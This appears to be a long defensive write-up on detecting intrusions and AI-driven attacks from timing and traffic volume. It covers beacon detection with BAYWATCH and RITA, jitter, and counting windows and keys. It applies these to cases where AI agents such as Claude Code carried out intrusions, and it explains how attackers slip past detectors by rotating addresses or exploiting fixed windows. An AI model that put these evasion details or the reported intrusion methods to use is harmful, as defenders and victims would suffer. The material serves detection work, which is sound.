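Defenders can correct for slow tools by separating tool run time from decision time where the logs allow. If the target's process records show that the agent's last command ran for 296 of the 300 seconds, the agent took only four seconds to issue its next command. Using four seconds instead of 300 brings *B* back to −0.5. This works only when the tool runs on a machine that the defender monitors.

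A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because squaring the deviations gives one extreme gap a lot of weight. If the agent repeats its ten gaps 100 times and one of those 1,000 gaps becomes a 300-second tool run, *B* is still 0.48.

A measure based on percentiles is less sensitive to a few extreme gaps. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (Stadlan, Birkett and Rife, 2026) divides the distance from the median to the 99th percentile by the distance from the median to the 75th. This ratio is about 5.6 for an exponential distribution, and a higher ratio indicates bursts. The paper rescales the ratio to an index on which 0 again means random timing. For the agent with 1,000 gaps, the index is about −0.48 with or without the single tool run. If tool runs made up more than 1% of the gaps, though, they would reach the 99th percentile and the index would rise sharply.

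Stadlan and colleagues designed the index to address a different weakness in *B*, which gives negative values for some heavy-tailed distributions and so wrongly suggests that they are more regular than chance. *B* can also be unreliable even with thousands of gaps. The index avoids the first problem and needs less data, but a session of 20 commands is too short to estimate a 99th percentile.

Both measures also leave out the order of the gaps. The memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next, captures part of it. A positive value means that short gaps tend to follow short gaps and long gaps tend to follow long ones. Moving the person's 28-second pause from the end of the sequence to the start leaves *B* at 0.30 but changes the memory coefficient from 0.30 to −0.16. Because moving one gap can change it this much, the coefficient is unreliable in a short session. In long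 records of email, phone calls and library loans, Goh and Barabási found strong burstiness but little memory.

Agents' timing can be irregular for reasons other than slow tools. Some of the best evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them on a schedule. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals and that human prompting would make them irregular. It treated a coefficient of variation below 0.5 (*B* below about −0.33) as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 (*B* above 0) as a sign of human prompting.

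*Form Without Function* (2026) used the same statistic and drew a very different conclusion. Among the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data, 99 had irregular gaps, with coefficients well above 0.7. The study still classified them as automated because their median gaps were below four minutes and often below one. The results may differ partly because *The Moltbook Illusion* used only posts, to isolate the schedule, while *Form Without Function* included comments, which an agent may write whenever another agent replies.

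*Autoreflection* (2026) gives other reasons a scheduled agent may act at odd times, including rate limits, retries after errors and an owner's laptop shutting down. It concludes that regular timing can show that activity is automated, but irregular timing leaves the question open. Likewise, in an intrusion, evenly spaced actions such as malware checking in at fixed intervals are strong evidence of software, but a high *B* is only weak evidence of a person.

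### Recognising a person's typing

Keystrokes give better evidence of a person than whole commands do. When someone types into a remote shell, each keystroke usually travels in its own small packet. Encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of those packets.

*Detecting Backdoors* (Zhang and Paxson, 2000) uses packet size and timing to find hidden remote-access services. In older remote-login traffic, 79% of the packets that users sent carried a single byte and 99.7% carried 20 bytes or fewer. The detector therefore looks for runs of packets no larger than 20 bytes, then checks whether at least 20% of the gaps between consecutive small packets last between 10 milliseconds and 2 seconds. Software tends to leave much shorter gaps. The tests are lax individually but worked well together.

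Excluding very short sessions, Zhang and Paxson's typing detector missed only 22 of 1,450 sessions over Telnet, an unencrypted forerunner of SSH. It flagged 57 of more than 12,000 connections of other kinds, but 45 of those were people typing to mail servers. It did less well at finding intruders, because most people who type are not intruders. In 20 minutes of traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, it flagged 220 connections. Zhang and Paxson inspected 75 of them and identified 60 as harmless uses such as games, chat and library catalogues, but couldn't identify the other 15.

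Intruders often log in to one compromised machine and use it to reach another, which hides where they are. Researchers call the machine in the middle a stepping stone. In a companion paper, *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000), Zhang and Paxson linked the two connections by their silences. When a person pauses and then presses a key, both connections become active again at almost the same moment. The method works in three steps:

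1. Treat a connection as idle once it has carried no new data for half a second.
2. Count an idle period on one connection as matching one on another if they end within 80 milliseconds of each other.
3. Link the connections if at least 30% of the idle periods match, measured on the connection with fewer of them, and if several matches occur in a row, always in the same order.

The last condition removes most coincidences. In a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the researchers first found 23 linked pairs among 3,831 connections by comparing the text they carried. The timing method found 21 of them with no false alarms. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds, too short to contain many idle periods. In a larger sample from the university, it found 74 pairs, including 32 that the text comparison had missed, and all 32 proved genuine.

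Zhang and Paxson found more than 100 stepping stones a day at the university, virtually all of them legitimate, although they had expected most to reveal intruders. Some users had to pass through a trusted machine to reach another, and one regularly logged in to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley.

Later work checks whether typing matches that of a particular user. In *Network Detection of Interactive SSH Impostors Using Deep Learning*, Piet, Sharma and colleagues trained a transformer on the timing and size of SSH packets to spot intruders who use stolen logins. However, since 2023 the standard OpenSSH client has by default sent keystrokes at fixed intervals and added fake ones after typing stops, which hides much of the typing pattern.

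An AI agent normally sends a whole command at once, so its traffic should lack the tiny packets that typing produces. Traffic from a person who pastes commands also lacks them, so their absence is only weak evidence of an agent, although a typing rhythm is good evidence of a person. The idle-period method may still work on agents, because an agent that waits several seconds for its model creates pauses that pass through a relay just as a person's do.

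### Working hours and time zones

A log covering days or weeks can also show when an operator sleeps. Defenders convert the timestamps to a common time zone, usually UTC, and count activity by hour and by day of the week. Counting the start of each burst is safer than counting every event, because one overnight scan can add thousands of events while its operator is asleep. Malmgren and colleagues make the same distinction in their email model, where the daily cycle governs when bursts begin.

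A few sessions can fall within office hours by chance. If *n* sessions start at random and independent times of day, the probability that they all fit within some eight-hour window is *n* × (1/3)^(*n* − 1). That is about 6% for five sessions and about one in 2,000 for ten. Sessions on the same day are rarely independent, so ten sessions spread over two weeks are much better evidence of a daily rhythm than ten in one afternoon.

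Regular hours of activity suggest a time zone but don't identify a country. Suppose an intruder is active from 01:00 to 09:00 UTC on most days. That matches a 9-to-5 day at UTC+8, which covers China, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. It also matches someone in California who works from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. in winter, or a night shift in Europe. Weekends, public holidays and a one-hour shift when clocks change can narrow the possibilities, but only if the record is long enough to include them.

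Activity with no daily break suggests automation or a team. *Autoreflection* notes that no person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looked for daily breaks as a sign that people were secretly controlling accounts on Moltbook. An agent that posts evenly around the clock should make about a third of its posts between midnight and 8 a.m. The study treated a share below 10% as a sign of human control, along with silences of more than 12 hours, extremely uneven hourly counts and posting almost entirely at weekends. These criteria flagged 942 accounts, or 8.8% of the sample. An alternative test, which flagged accounts whose gaps between posts had a coefficient of variation above 1.0, found 2,142, or 20.1%. Because these two plausible tests gave such different results, neither figure is a reliable count of human-controlled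 accounts.

The overnight test also depends on the time zone. The study used midnight to 8 a.m. US Eastern Time. During the US winter, a person in Singapore who posted evenly from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time would make half of those posts within that window, and the test would classify them as an agent. Defenders can avoid this problem by looking for a quiet period at any hour, as the test for long silences does.

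Shift work, scheduled jobs and teams in several time zones weaken these inferences. A team that hands over work every eight hours can be active 24 hours a day without any automation, while one person on night shifts can appear to live on another continent. A job scheduled for 9 a.m. on weekdays produces traffic during office hours even if nobody is present. An agent may also follow office hours if its operator starts it each morning, or if it waits for the victim's employees to log in. Intruders can also imitate office hours deliberately.

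The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report left agents running while they were away. In such cases, analysts may learn more about the people from the hours when new targets or changes of plan appear than from total activity.

Fast intrusions may not last long enough to show any daily rhythm. The ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated took less than 10 hours, which one person could work in a single long day. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted several days and was busiest on a Saturday, but a person could also have worked through that weekend.

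## Regular check-ins from compromised machines

Intruders often leave a program, called an implant, on a compromised machine so that they can keep controlling it. Firewalls usually block outside connections to the implant, so the implant contacts the attacker's server itself, collects any waiting commands, waits for a while and connects again. These repeated check-ins are called beaconing.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for authorised security testing that criminals also use. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) describes its three parts: a client program where the operator enters commands, a server that forwards them, and an implant on each compromised machine. The operator may enter commands at any time, but the implant checks in on its own timer. The timing of check-ins therefore reflects the implant's settings and gives little indication of whether the operator is a person or an AI agent.

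Check-ins appear in the connection log even when the traffic is encrypted. An implant that connects every 10 minutes and finds no commands adds 144 very similar entries a day.

### How BAYWATCH searches for a period

One well-documented detection system is BAYWATCH. Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016), in *BAYWATCH*, ran it on more than 30 billion web proxy events, collected over five months at a company with more than 130,000 user devices. It uses eight filtering steps to remove legitimate check-ins. Five of the researchers give more detail in an IBM patent, *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic* (2017). In outline, the method in the patent is:

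1. Group connections by source and destination, such as one laptop and one domain name, and remove known harmless services.
2. List the gaps for each pair to the nearest second, and prepare coarser versions that cover weeks or months.
3. Compute a periodogram, which measures how strongly the connections repeat at each possible period.
4. Shuffle the data at random and keep only periods stronger than the strongest one in the shuffled versions.
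5. Check the remaining periods with autocorrelation.
6. Rank the pairs that are left, so that analysts see the most suspicious first.

For *n* connections at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the strength of a period of *T* seconds is:

power(*T*) = |Σ exp(−2π*i* *t*ₖ ÷ *T*)|² ÷ *n*

The calculation is like marking each connection on a clock face whose hand takes *T* seconds to go round. If the connections are exactly *T* seconds apart, every mark lands on the same spot and the power is *n*. Random connections leave marks scattered around the face, and the power averages about 1. In practice, a Fourier transform does this calculation for thousands of periods at once.

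A periodogram can also peak at the wrong period. Connections exactly 60 seconds apart always fall at the same point in a 30-second cycle, so the periodogram has a second peak at 30 seconds. Autocorrelation resolves this by comparing the series with a time-shifted copy of itself. The two match well at shifts of 60, 120 and 180 seconds, but not at 30. *Online Binary Models are Promising for Distinguishing Temporally Consistent Computer Usage Profiles* (2021) used the same check on records of computer use, accepting a period only if the first five autocorrelation peaks fell at its multiples.

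Shuffling is necessary because a periodogram tests so many periods that some will look strong by chance. Shuffling keeps the number of connections but destroys their timing, which shows how strong a chance peak can get. According to *Periodicity significance testing with null-signal templates* (2024), a paper on astronomical data, this is valid only if the background consists of independent, identically distributed values. Network traffic often doesn't meet that condition. A laptop used only during office hours has clustered connections, so shuffling them across the whole day makes almost any real record look unusually structured by comparison. Shuffling only within the laptop's active hours reduces the problem.

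The ranking combines the autocorrelation score with the share of gaps that match the period. In the patent's example, the gaps are 2, 5, 3, 5, 10, 5, 5 and 3 seconds. Four of the eight match a 5-second period, so the share is 0.5. A pair moves up the ranking if its domain name looks randomly generated, and down if many other machines visit the same destination.

Hu and colleagues report that BAYWATCH reliably exposed malicious check-ins, but its periodicity test did less well when other researchers tried it. In *MORTON*, Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues (2020) took a week of domain-name lookups from 16,000 devices at eight companies and added simulated check-ins, 2 to 12 hours apart, to 5% of the devices. Even at its strictest setting, the BAYWATCH test had a false-alarm rate of 14.4%. A random series should look more periodic than 100 shuffled versions of itself only about 1% of the time, so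 many of these false alarms probably came from harmless software that really was periodic.

Daihes and colleagues also ran the test for a week on real traffic from two companies with 20,000 users. It flagged 365 pairs, and VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security vendors, supported a malicious verdict for only 19% of them. They did not test BAYWATCH's full filtering and ranking, so their results are better evidence about testing for periodicity alone than about the whole system. They were also promoting a rival detector.

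### How jitter affects each test

Operators often make check-ins less regular by adding jitter, which is random variation in the gaps between them. *The Jitter-Trap* (2025), from the data-security company Varonis, examines a Cobalt Strike configuration with a 60-second sleep and 20% jitter. Most gaps were between 48 and 72 seconds, and every length in that range was about equally likely. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, so here it is 24 ÷ √12, or about 6.9 seconds.

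If each gap varies independently, the timing errors accumulate. After *n* check-ins, the typical difference from a strict 60-second schedule is 6.9 × √*n* seconds. After 75 check-ins, the difference is about one full period, so the time of the first check-in no longer helps predict where in the minute the next one will fall.

This limits how strong the peak in the periodogram can become. The table shows the expected power at a period of 60 seconds, on the scale where random timing averages 1:

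| Record | Check-ins | Exact 60-second gaps | Gaps of 48–72 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 75 minutes | 75 | 75 | 6.9 |
| 1 day | 1,440 | 1,440 | 7.2 |

The peak keeps growing as the defender records more traffic if the gaps are exact, but independent jitter makes it level off at about 7.2. This limit is (1 + *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), where *c* is sin(0.4π) ÷ (0.4π), or about 0.757. A one-day periodogram at one-second resolution covers 43,200 frequencies, and its strongest chance peak is typically about 11. The jittered check-ins are still detectable because their power spreads over periods from roughly 57 to 63 seconds and fluctuates enough that some of these periods exceed 11. However, they produce a broad hump, which a detector looking for one sharp peak may miss.

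Splitting the day into 24 one-hour windows and averaging their periodograms makes the hump easier to detect. The hump stays at about 6.8, while the typical fluctuation in the random background falls from 1 to about 0.2. Autocorrelation similarly needs coarser time bins. Only about one in 24 jittered check-ins has another 60 seconds after it, to the nearest second, so one-second bins would show almost no correlation.

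The histogram of gaps stays sharp however long the record is, because every gap is between 48 and 72 seconds. The burstiness parameter *B* is about −0.79, close to the −1 of perfectly regular events. If connections arrived at random with the same average gap, the chance of ten consecutive gaps falling in this range would be about one in 200 million. Ten minutes of data is therefore enough to rule out random timing, but a harmless program with a timer could produce the same pattern.

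*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) compares the histogram of gaps between connections with that of a strictly periodic series and labels the connections automated if the two are close enough. Defenders can adjust the comparison to tolerate outliers and some jitter. Varonis instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-square tests to check whether the gaps follow a uniform distribution. Gaps in ordinary traffic are rarely spread evenly between sharp limits, so jitter with this pattern is a clue that the connections are automated.

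Histograms work less well when the log is incomplete or mixes several activities. A missing check-in merges two gaps into one lasting 96 to 144 seconds, and an unrelated visit to the same server splits a gap in two. Daihes and colleagues found this weakness in WARP, a method that looks for repeating patterns in the gaps. WARP was the most accurate method when the data was complete. It had a 97% chance of scoring a random malicious case above a random harmless one, compared with 85% for BAYWATCH. They then deleted increasing shares of the malicious lookups, up to 90%. On a scale from 0 to 1 summarising how well detection held up, BAYWATCH scored 0.70 and WARP 0.40.

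The histogram is therefore the better first test for jittered check-ins between one machine and one server in a fairly complete log. A periodogram is better when records are missing, when several machines share an address, or when a program follows a fixed schedule. If a program is scheduled to check in at the start of each minute and is up to 12 seconds early or late, its errors don't accumulate, so a day of check-ins gives an expected power of over 800 instead of 7.2.

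The choice also affects shuffling, which has to move the connections to new times. If a defender only reorders independent gaps, the result is another equally plausible series of check-ins, so even a real implant won't stand out.

### RITA's dispersion and skewness scores

RITA, an open-source tool from the security company Active Countermeasures, uses simpler statistics. It reads Zeek's connection logs and scores each pair of machines from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more regular connections. The score depends partly on two properties of the gaps:

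- Dispersion is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the gaps from their own median.
- Skewness is (*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) ÷ (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁), where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ are the quartiles. It is zero when the quartiles are symmetrical.

The quartiles of the jittered gaps are 54, 60 and 66 seconds, so the gaps have a skewness of 0 and a dispersion of 6 seconds. Random connections with the same average gap would have a skewness of about 0.26 and a dispersion of about 29 seconds. Both measures use only the middle of the distribution, so a few extreme gaps hardly affect them.

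In sample output from Active Countermeasures, one machine connected to the same address 210 times. The gaps between connections varied by more than eight hours, probably because the machine was sometimes off. But more than half of the gaps were exactly 300 seconds, so the dispersion was still zero and the pair scored 0.838. RITA also measures the dispersion and skewness of the amount of data in each connection.

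Moderate jitter does not always defeat this kind of scoring. For *Malware of the Day*, Active Countermeasures tested its AC-Hunter product on check-ins with a 300-second delay and 25% jitter. The histogram looked ragged, but AC-Hunter still scored it at 100%.

In a newer test, RITA scored every kind of traffic 0.0, but the runs were too short to show that it fails completely. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) used 60-second runs to simulate 11 kinds of traffic, including implants and AI agents calling remote tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Sohail explains that the simulated implants produced fewer than 12 connection records per run, too few for RITA to score, but attributes the agents' zeros to irregular pauses while a model reasons.

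That explanation is doubtful because one simulated agent sent requests at regular intervals and also scored zero. The agent with irregular pauses averaged about five seconds between requests, so it would have made only about a dozen requests per run. The experiment does not show whether RITA would mistake an ordinary AI agent for an implant over a full day of traffic.

### Harmless programs that check in

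Many ordinary programs connect on a timer. Software checks for updates, monitoring tools report that a server is working, and chat clients look for new messages. Computers also synchronise their clocks using the Network Time Protocol, which Active Countermeasures' *Beacon Analysis* calls the most common false positive. Clock requests usually go out every 15 to 60 minutes and are always the same size, so they look exactly like an idle implant. Defenders can exclude them by listing the time servers the organisation uses.

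Other harmless traffic that resembles check-ins is harder to list in advance. In a draft master's thesis from 2025 that reimplements BAYWATCH, Nikkhah Nasab found that the gaps between ordinary web requests clustered at multiples of 10 seconds and of 5 minutes. Varonis found fixed intervals in 8.25% of harmless traffic and jitter-like intervals in 3.95%. Because jitter is rarer, adding it can make an implant more conspicuous. Still, nearly 4% of harmless traffic is far more than analysts could investigate.

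In *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied university networks that contacted more than 500,000 domain names a day, of which more than 15,000 received periodic traffic. They trained a model to rank the periodic domains and sent analysts about 10 cases a day. Ranking the domains using other evidence therefore narrowed the list by a larger factor than the periodicity test did.

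A rarely contacted destination is one of the most useful signs of compromise. Thousands of machines in a company may contact the same update server, while only one or two may contact an intruder's server. Daihes and colleagues excluded the 500,000 most popular websites and any domain that at least 3% of devices had looked up during the week. This removes most update checks, but it would also hide an implant that had spread to that many devices.

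Transfer size helps detection because an idle implant tends to exchange almost the same amount of data at each check-in. Elastic, a search and security software company, measures this with the coefficient of variation of the bytes transferred. It first discards the highest and lowest values, because occasional spikes made some real check-ins look too variable. Those spikes might occur when the implant receives a command or returns data. Consistent sizes can distinguish an implant from much ordinary browsing, but not from time synchronisation.

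Persistence is how long the pattern lasts. A web page that refreshes share prices every minute stops when someone closes it, whereas an implant usually keeps checking in for as long as the machine is on, including overnight. An installed update checker does too, so persistence mainly helps rule out false alarms from browsers.

A harmless program can pass all three checks. In the field trial, the BAYWATCH test flagged a device that contacted Gandalf, an online tool for traders, every two minutes. Few other employees are likely to use such a tool, and someone could easily leave it open for days. An analyst would have to find out what the site was.

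### Long intervals and hidden destinations

Defenders have to watch for longer when an implant waits longer between check-ins. Recording ten intervals takes 10 minutes if the implant connects every minute, but five days if it connects every 12 hours. A company that keeps connection logs for only a week would have about 14 check-ins to analyse at the 12-hour interval, minus any the machine missed while it was off. To detect slow check-ins, BAYWATCH combines daily records into weeks or months at a coarser time resolution.

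Collecting more data does not help if the intrusion ends first. The ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated took less than 10 hours, so an implant on a 12-hour timer might have checked in only once. Detecting slow check-ins is more useful for finding intruders who want to keep their access for months.

Sometimes many check-ins share one connection, leaving too few connections for a detector to count. One of Sohail's simulated implants sent about 10 requests a second, yet Zeek recorded fewer than 12 connections a minute, probably because the software reused connections. Web proxy logs record individual requests, so they can show the timing if the proxy can decrypt the traffic.

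Grouping traffic by destination can also miss an implant that spreads its check-ins over several servers, because each pair of device and server then shows only part of the pattern. When Daihes and colleagues simulated implants that switched among three to six domain names, the chance that BAYWATCH would score a random malicious case above a random harmless one fell from 85% to 72%. Their own detector stayed at 85% because it removed popular domains and then analyzed all of a device's remaining lookups together.

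Check-ins are harder to detect when they go through popular public services. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that attackers may place instructions for compromised machines on popular websites and social media, and the Hugging Face intruder also used public web services for control. Employees visit such sites all day, so their traffic breaks up the regular gaps between check-ins in the log, and a filter for rare destinations discards the connections. Records from the machine itself can help because they may show that an unfamiliar program made the connections instead of a browser.

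## Traffic volume and what it is counted against

An implant's check-ins are regular but small. Most other stages of an intrusion make an account or machine do more than usual, such as contacting more systems or sending out more data. Defenders can detect the increase by counting events, but the result depends on how long they count for and what they count by, which is called the counting key. If an intruder uses one stolen password to send 1,000 requests through 1,000 addresses, a defender finds one request per address when counting by address, but 1,000 requests when counting by password.

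### What each measure reveals

Defenders mainly use five measures of volume, which suit different stages of an intrusion:

| Measure | Stages it reveals best |
|---|---|
| Events per unit of time | Scanning, password guessing, exploration |
| Distinct targets contacted | Scanning, lateral movement |
| Share of failed attempts | Scanning, password guessing, trying stolen credentials on new systems |
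| Simultaneous sessions | Lateral movement, parallel work after a break-in |
| Bytes sent | Exfiltration |

Counting events alone can flag the wrong machine. A busy laptop might send 10,000 requests in an hour to five servers, while a scanner sends 250 requests to 250 machines. The scanner contacts 50 times as many machines as the laptop, even though it sends one-fortieth as many requests.

Most of a scanner's attempts fail because it contacts addresses where nothing is listening, whereas ordinary users mostly connect to systems that exist. A failure rate is reliable only over a reasonable number of attempts, since an employee who mistypes a password once and gives up has a failure rate of 100%. The threshold random walk, a statistical test for scanners, addresses this by weighing each success and failure as it arrives. Failure rates can also miss an intruder with a working stolen password,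 who may cause no failures.

The average number of simultaneous sessions equals the rate at which sessions start multiplied by their average length. An account that starts 20 three-minute sessions an hour has one open on average. If it suddenly has eight open, either sessions are starting more often or they are lasting longer. Only more frequent starts suggest that someone is working in parallel.

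The number of bytes sent is the most direct sign of exfiltration, but only if the stolen data is large. A private SSH key is usually no more than a few kilobytes, but it can give access to a whole server. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect AI agents to make this measure less useful, because an agent could read the data inside the victim's network and send out only the valuable parts.

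### The length of the counting window

Every traffic count covers a period called the counting window. A short burst may not stand out in a long window, nor slow activity in a short one. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day intrusion in which an AI attack tool made 56 calls to Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 141 milliseconds.

Suppose that an account normally makes 600 calls an hour at random, as in a Poisson process. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. The last two columns show how many standard deviations above normal the count would be after a 56-call burst, and during a slow intrusion that adds one call a minute:

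| Window | Normal count | Standard deviation | Burst of 56 calls | One extra call a minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 10 | 3.2 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 24.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 day | 14,400 | 120 | 0.5 | 12.0 |

The burst is obvious in a one-minute window but invisible in a daily total, and the reverse is true of the slow intrusion. If traffic follows a Poisson process, making the window 100 times longer makes a single burst stand out a tenth as much and steady activity ten times as much. Defenders therefore need to count over several windows at once. Real traffic is usually burstier, so both kinds of attack would stand out less than calculated here.

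A rule that counts calls in fixed blocks of time can also miss a burst that crosses from one block into the next. Elastic's rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* raises an alert when one AWS identity (a user or a role) makes more than five different discovery calls within 10 seconds through Amazon's command-line tool. Its query divides time into fixed blocks. If an intruder makes ten different calls in four seconds and a block ends after the fifth, each block contains only five calls and the rule raises no alert. A sliding window, which can start at any moment, would contain all ten. Elastic gives the rule a low severity because administrators and automated systems also make many such calls in a short time.

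### Twelve calls from eleven addresses

Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion that shows how much the counting key matters. The cloud-security company Sysdig recorded it on 10 May 2026. The main events, in UTC, were:

- 18:23:44: The intruder connected to an internet-facing marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code, through a flaw that gives outsiders a command line.
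- 18:24:14: The intruder began searching the machine for passwords and keys, and obtained two AWS credentials.
- 19:26:31: The intruder made the first call to AWS with one of them.
- 19:26:52: The intruder first requested an SSH key from Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys.
- 19:30:30: The intruder used that key to log in to a bastion, a server that acts as a gateway to an internal network.
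- 19:32:23: The intruder sent the last recorded database command.

Sysdig says the whole chain took less than an hour, but these times span nearly 69 minutes. Sysdig's timeline shows no activity for 48 of those minutes, after the notebook session ended. In the last part of the chain, the intruder took 113 seconds to open eight SSH sessions from six addresses and copy the internal database. The three database commands came within 30 seconds of each other.

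The requests to Secrets Manager passed through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations around the world. The intruder made 12 requests in 22 seconds, and they reached AWS from 11 addresses. The largest count in that period depends on the key:

| Counting key | Largest count in 22 seconds |
|---|---:|
| Source address | 2 |
| Credential | 12, or at least 6 if the intruder used both |
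| Network operator (Cloudflare) | 12 |

Only a limit as low as one request per address would have caught these requests. The same requests form a burst when counted by credential. Counting by network operator also groups them, but the count would include requests from the many legitimate services that use Cloudflare.

A defender who counts events by the right key can still miss an attack by counting the wrong events. Elastic's discovery rule counts the different kinds of call each identity makes, so it would count the intruder's 12 repeats of the same call as one. Counting each identity's requests for secrets would have shown the burst.

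Adding the address to a key can also undo the benefit of counting by identity. Elastic's *AWS S3 Rapid Bucket Posture API Calls from a Single Principal* detects someone checking the settings of more than 15 storage containers, but it counts each combination of identity and source address separately. An intruder who checked 44 containers evenly through 11 addresses would not trigger it, because each combination would reach only four, even though the identity's total would be almost three times the limit. The narrower key is meant to avoid false alarms, which the combined activity of many machines could cause, since they may share one identity.

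### How much of the Sysdig attribution rests on timing

Clark concludes that an AI agent carried out the work after the break-in. His argument relies mainly on what the commands contained, because speed, parallel sessions and changing addresses are also common in sophisticated scripts. He points to four features:

- The intruder copied database tables without having found anything that identified the application they belonged to.
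- One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do".
- The commands put markers between results, limited their length and hid error messages, which suits a program that has to read the output.
- Later commands used values from earlier output, such as a database password that the intruder had just found in a file.

The reused values are the best evidence that something was reading the results during the attack, although Clark accepts that a script could reuse values with enough programming. The choice of tables is weaker evidence. The intruder listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one and could have read the names there, although Clark thinks the intruder guessed them. A script that a language model wrote in advance could also contain the comment and the markers. An agent is still the simplest explanation for all four features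 together.

Timing supports only one step of the argument. Clark says a person might leave such a comment, but not while working from six addresses with less than a second between commands. But in the same passage, Clark gives a pace of one block of commands every 10 seconds, and the five blocks printed with times are 8 to 22 seconds apart. A person could paste prepared commands at that pace while software changed the address. The timing fits an agent, but it would not have identified one without the commands.

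### When other keys work better

Counting by credential worked in the Sysdig case because the intruder changed addresses but had few credentials. The intrusion Elastic describes involved eight AWS identities in four accounts, so each identity's count would have shown only part of the activity.

Counting requests by address sometimes works better than counting them by user agent, the text label that normally names the browser or program making a request. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a script that searched honeypots for files containing cloud and AI credentials. The script used between 43 and 473 false user agents in each run, many copied from well-known AI crawlers, so counting by user agent would have made each run look like dozens or hundreds of visitors. The operator used only six addresses in six days, so counting by address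 would have kept each run together.

An attacker can also split traffic so widely that neither key helps. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the cloud-security company Wiz tracked in October and November 2026. Almost every request came from a different address, and the operator used more than 220 addresses against one organisation. The operator tried stolen credentials, but also public sign-up pages and open storage, which require no credential. Wiz linked activity at more than a dozen organisations partly through a distinctive build of Amazon's programming library and a task number that kept rising from one victim to the next. These worked as counting keys because the attack software labelled its own work, but an operator could change those labels.

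A defender can also count requests against the target. DataDome's *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports an attack in April that sent 2.45 billion requests to one website in five hours. The requests came from 1.2 million addresses, each averaging about one every nine seconds, and triggered no traditional rate limit. Counted against the website, they averaged about 136,000 a second. This was a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a site rather than break into it, but an intruder can spread password guesses over many addresses in the same way.

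Every key can also group harmless activity together:

| Counting key | What splits an attacker's activity | What makes a harmless count high |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Proxies that change the address | Many employees sharing one office address |
| Credential | Several stolen credentials, or none | Many machines sharing one service account |
| User agent | False labels | Many people using the same browser |
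| Target | Spreading the work over many targets | A popular website or busy server |

Counting traffic against several keys makes it harder for an attacker to keep every count low. A password-guessing campaign that uses a new address for each attempt may still produce an unusual number of failed logins on one account. If the attacker also changes accounts, the failures may add up at the login server.

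### GTG-1002 and the rate of requests

Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002 shows that who counts the traffic also matters. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

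Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, developing an attack and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion campaign.

Some accounts of GTG-1002 give its speed as thousands of requests per second. That was an error in Anthropic's announcement, which Anthropic corrected the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three requests a second, 5,000 requests take almost 28 minutes rather than a few seconds. An ordinary script could easily send requests faster than that.

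Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so its figures count the AI's requests, not the traffic that victims recorded. A single instruction to run a network scanner may produce thousands of connections to a victim, while a request to sort stolen files produces none. The attackers also worked on several targets at once. If they had spread three requests a second evenly over 30 organisations, each would have received one every 10 seconds.

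Anthropic says it based its estimate of 80 to 90% on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It also noticed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote as text, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. Such evidence is stronger for a model provider than for a victim, because Anthropic already knew that a model was at work and only had to infer from the pace that nobody was approving each step. The report doesn't explain whether the percentage is a share of requests, tasks or time.

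The estimate also covers only tactical work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to do the hardest part, building the software that coordinated Claude. He added that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The usage logs therefore showed human working hours even though AI did most of the work.

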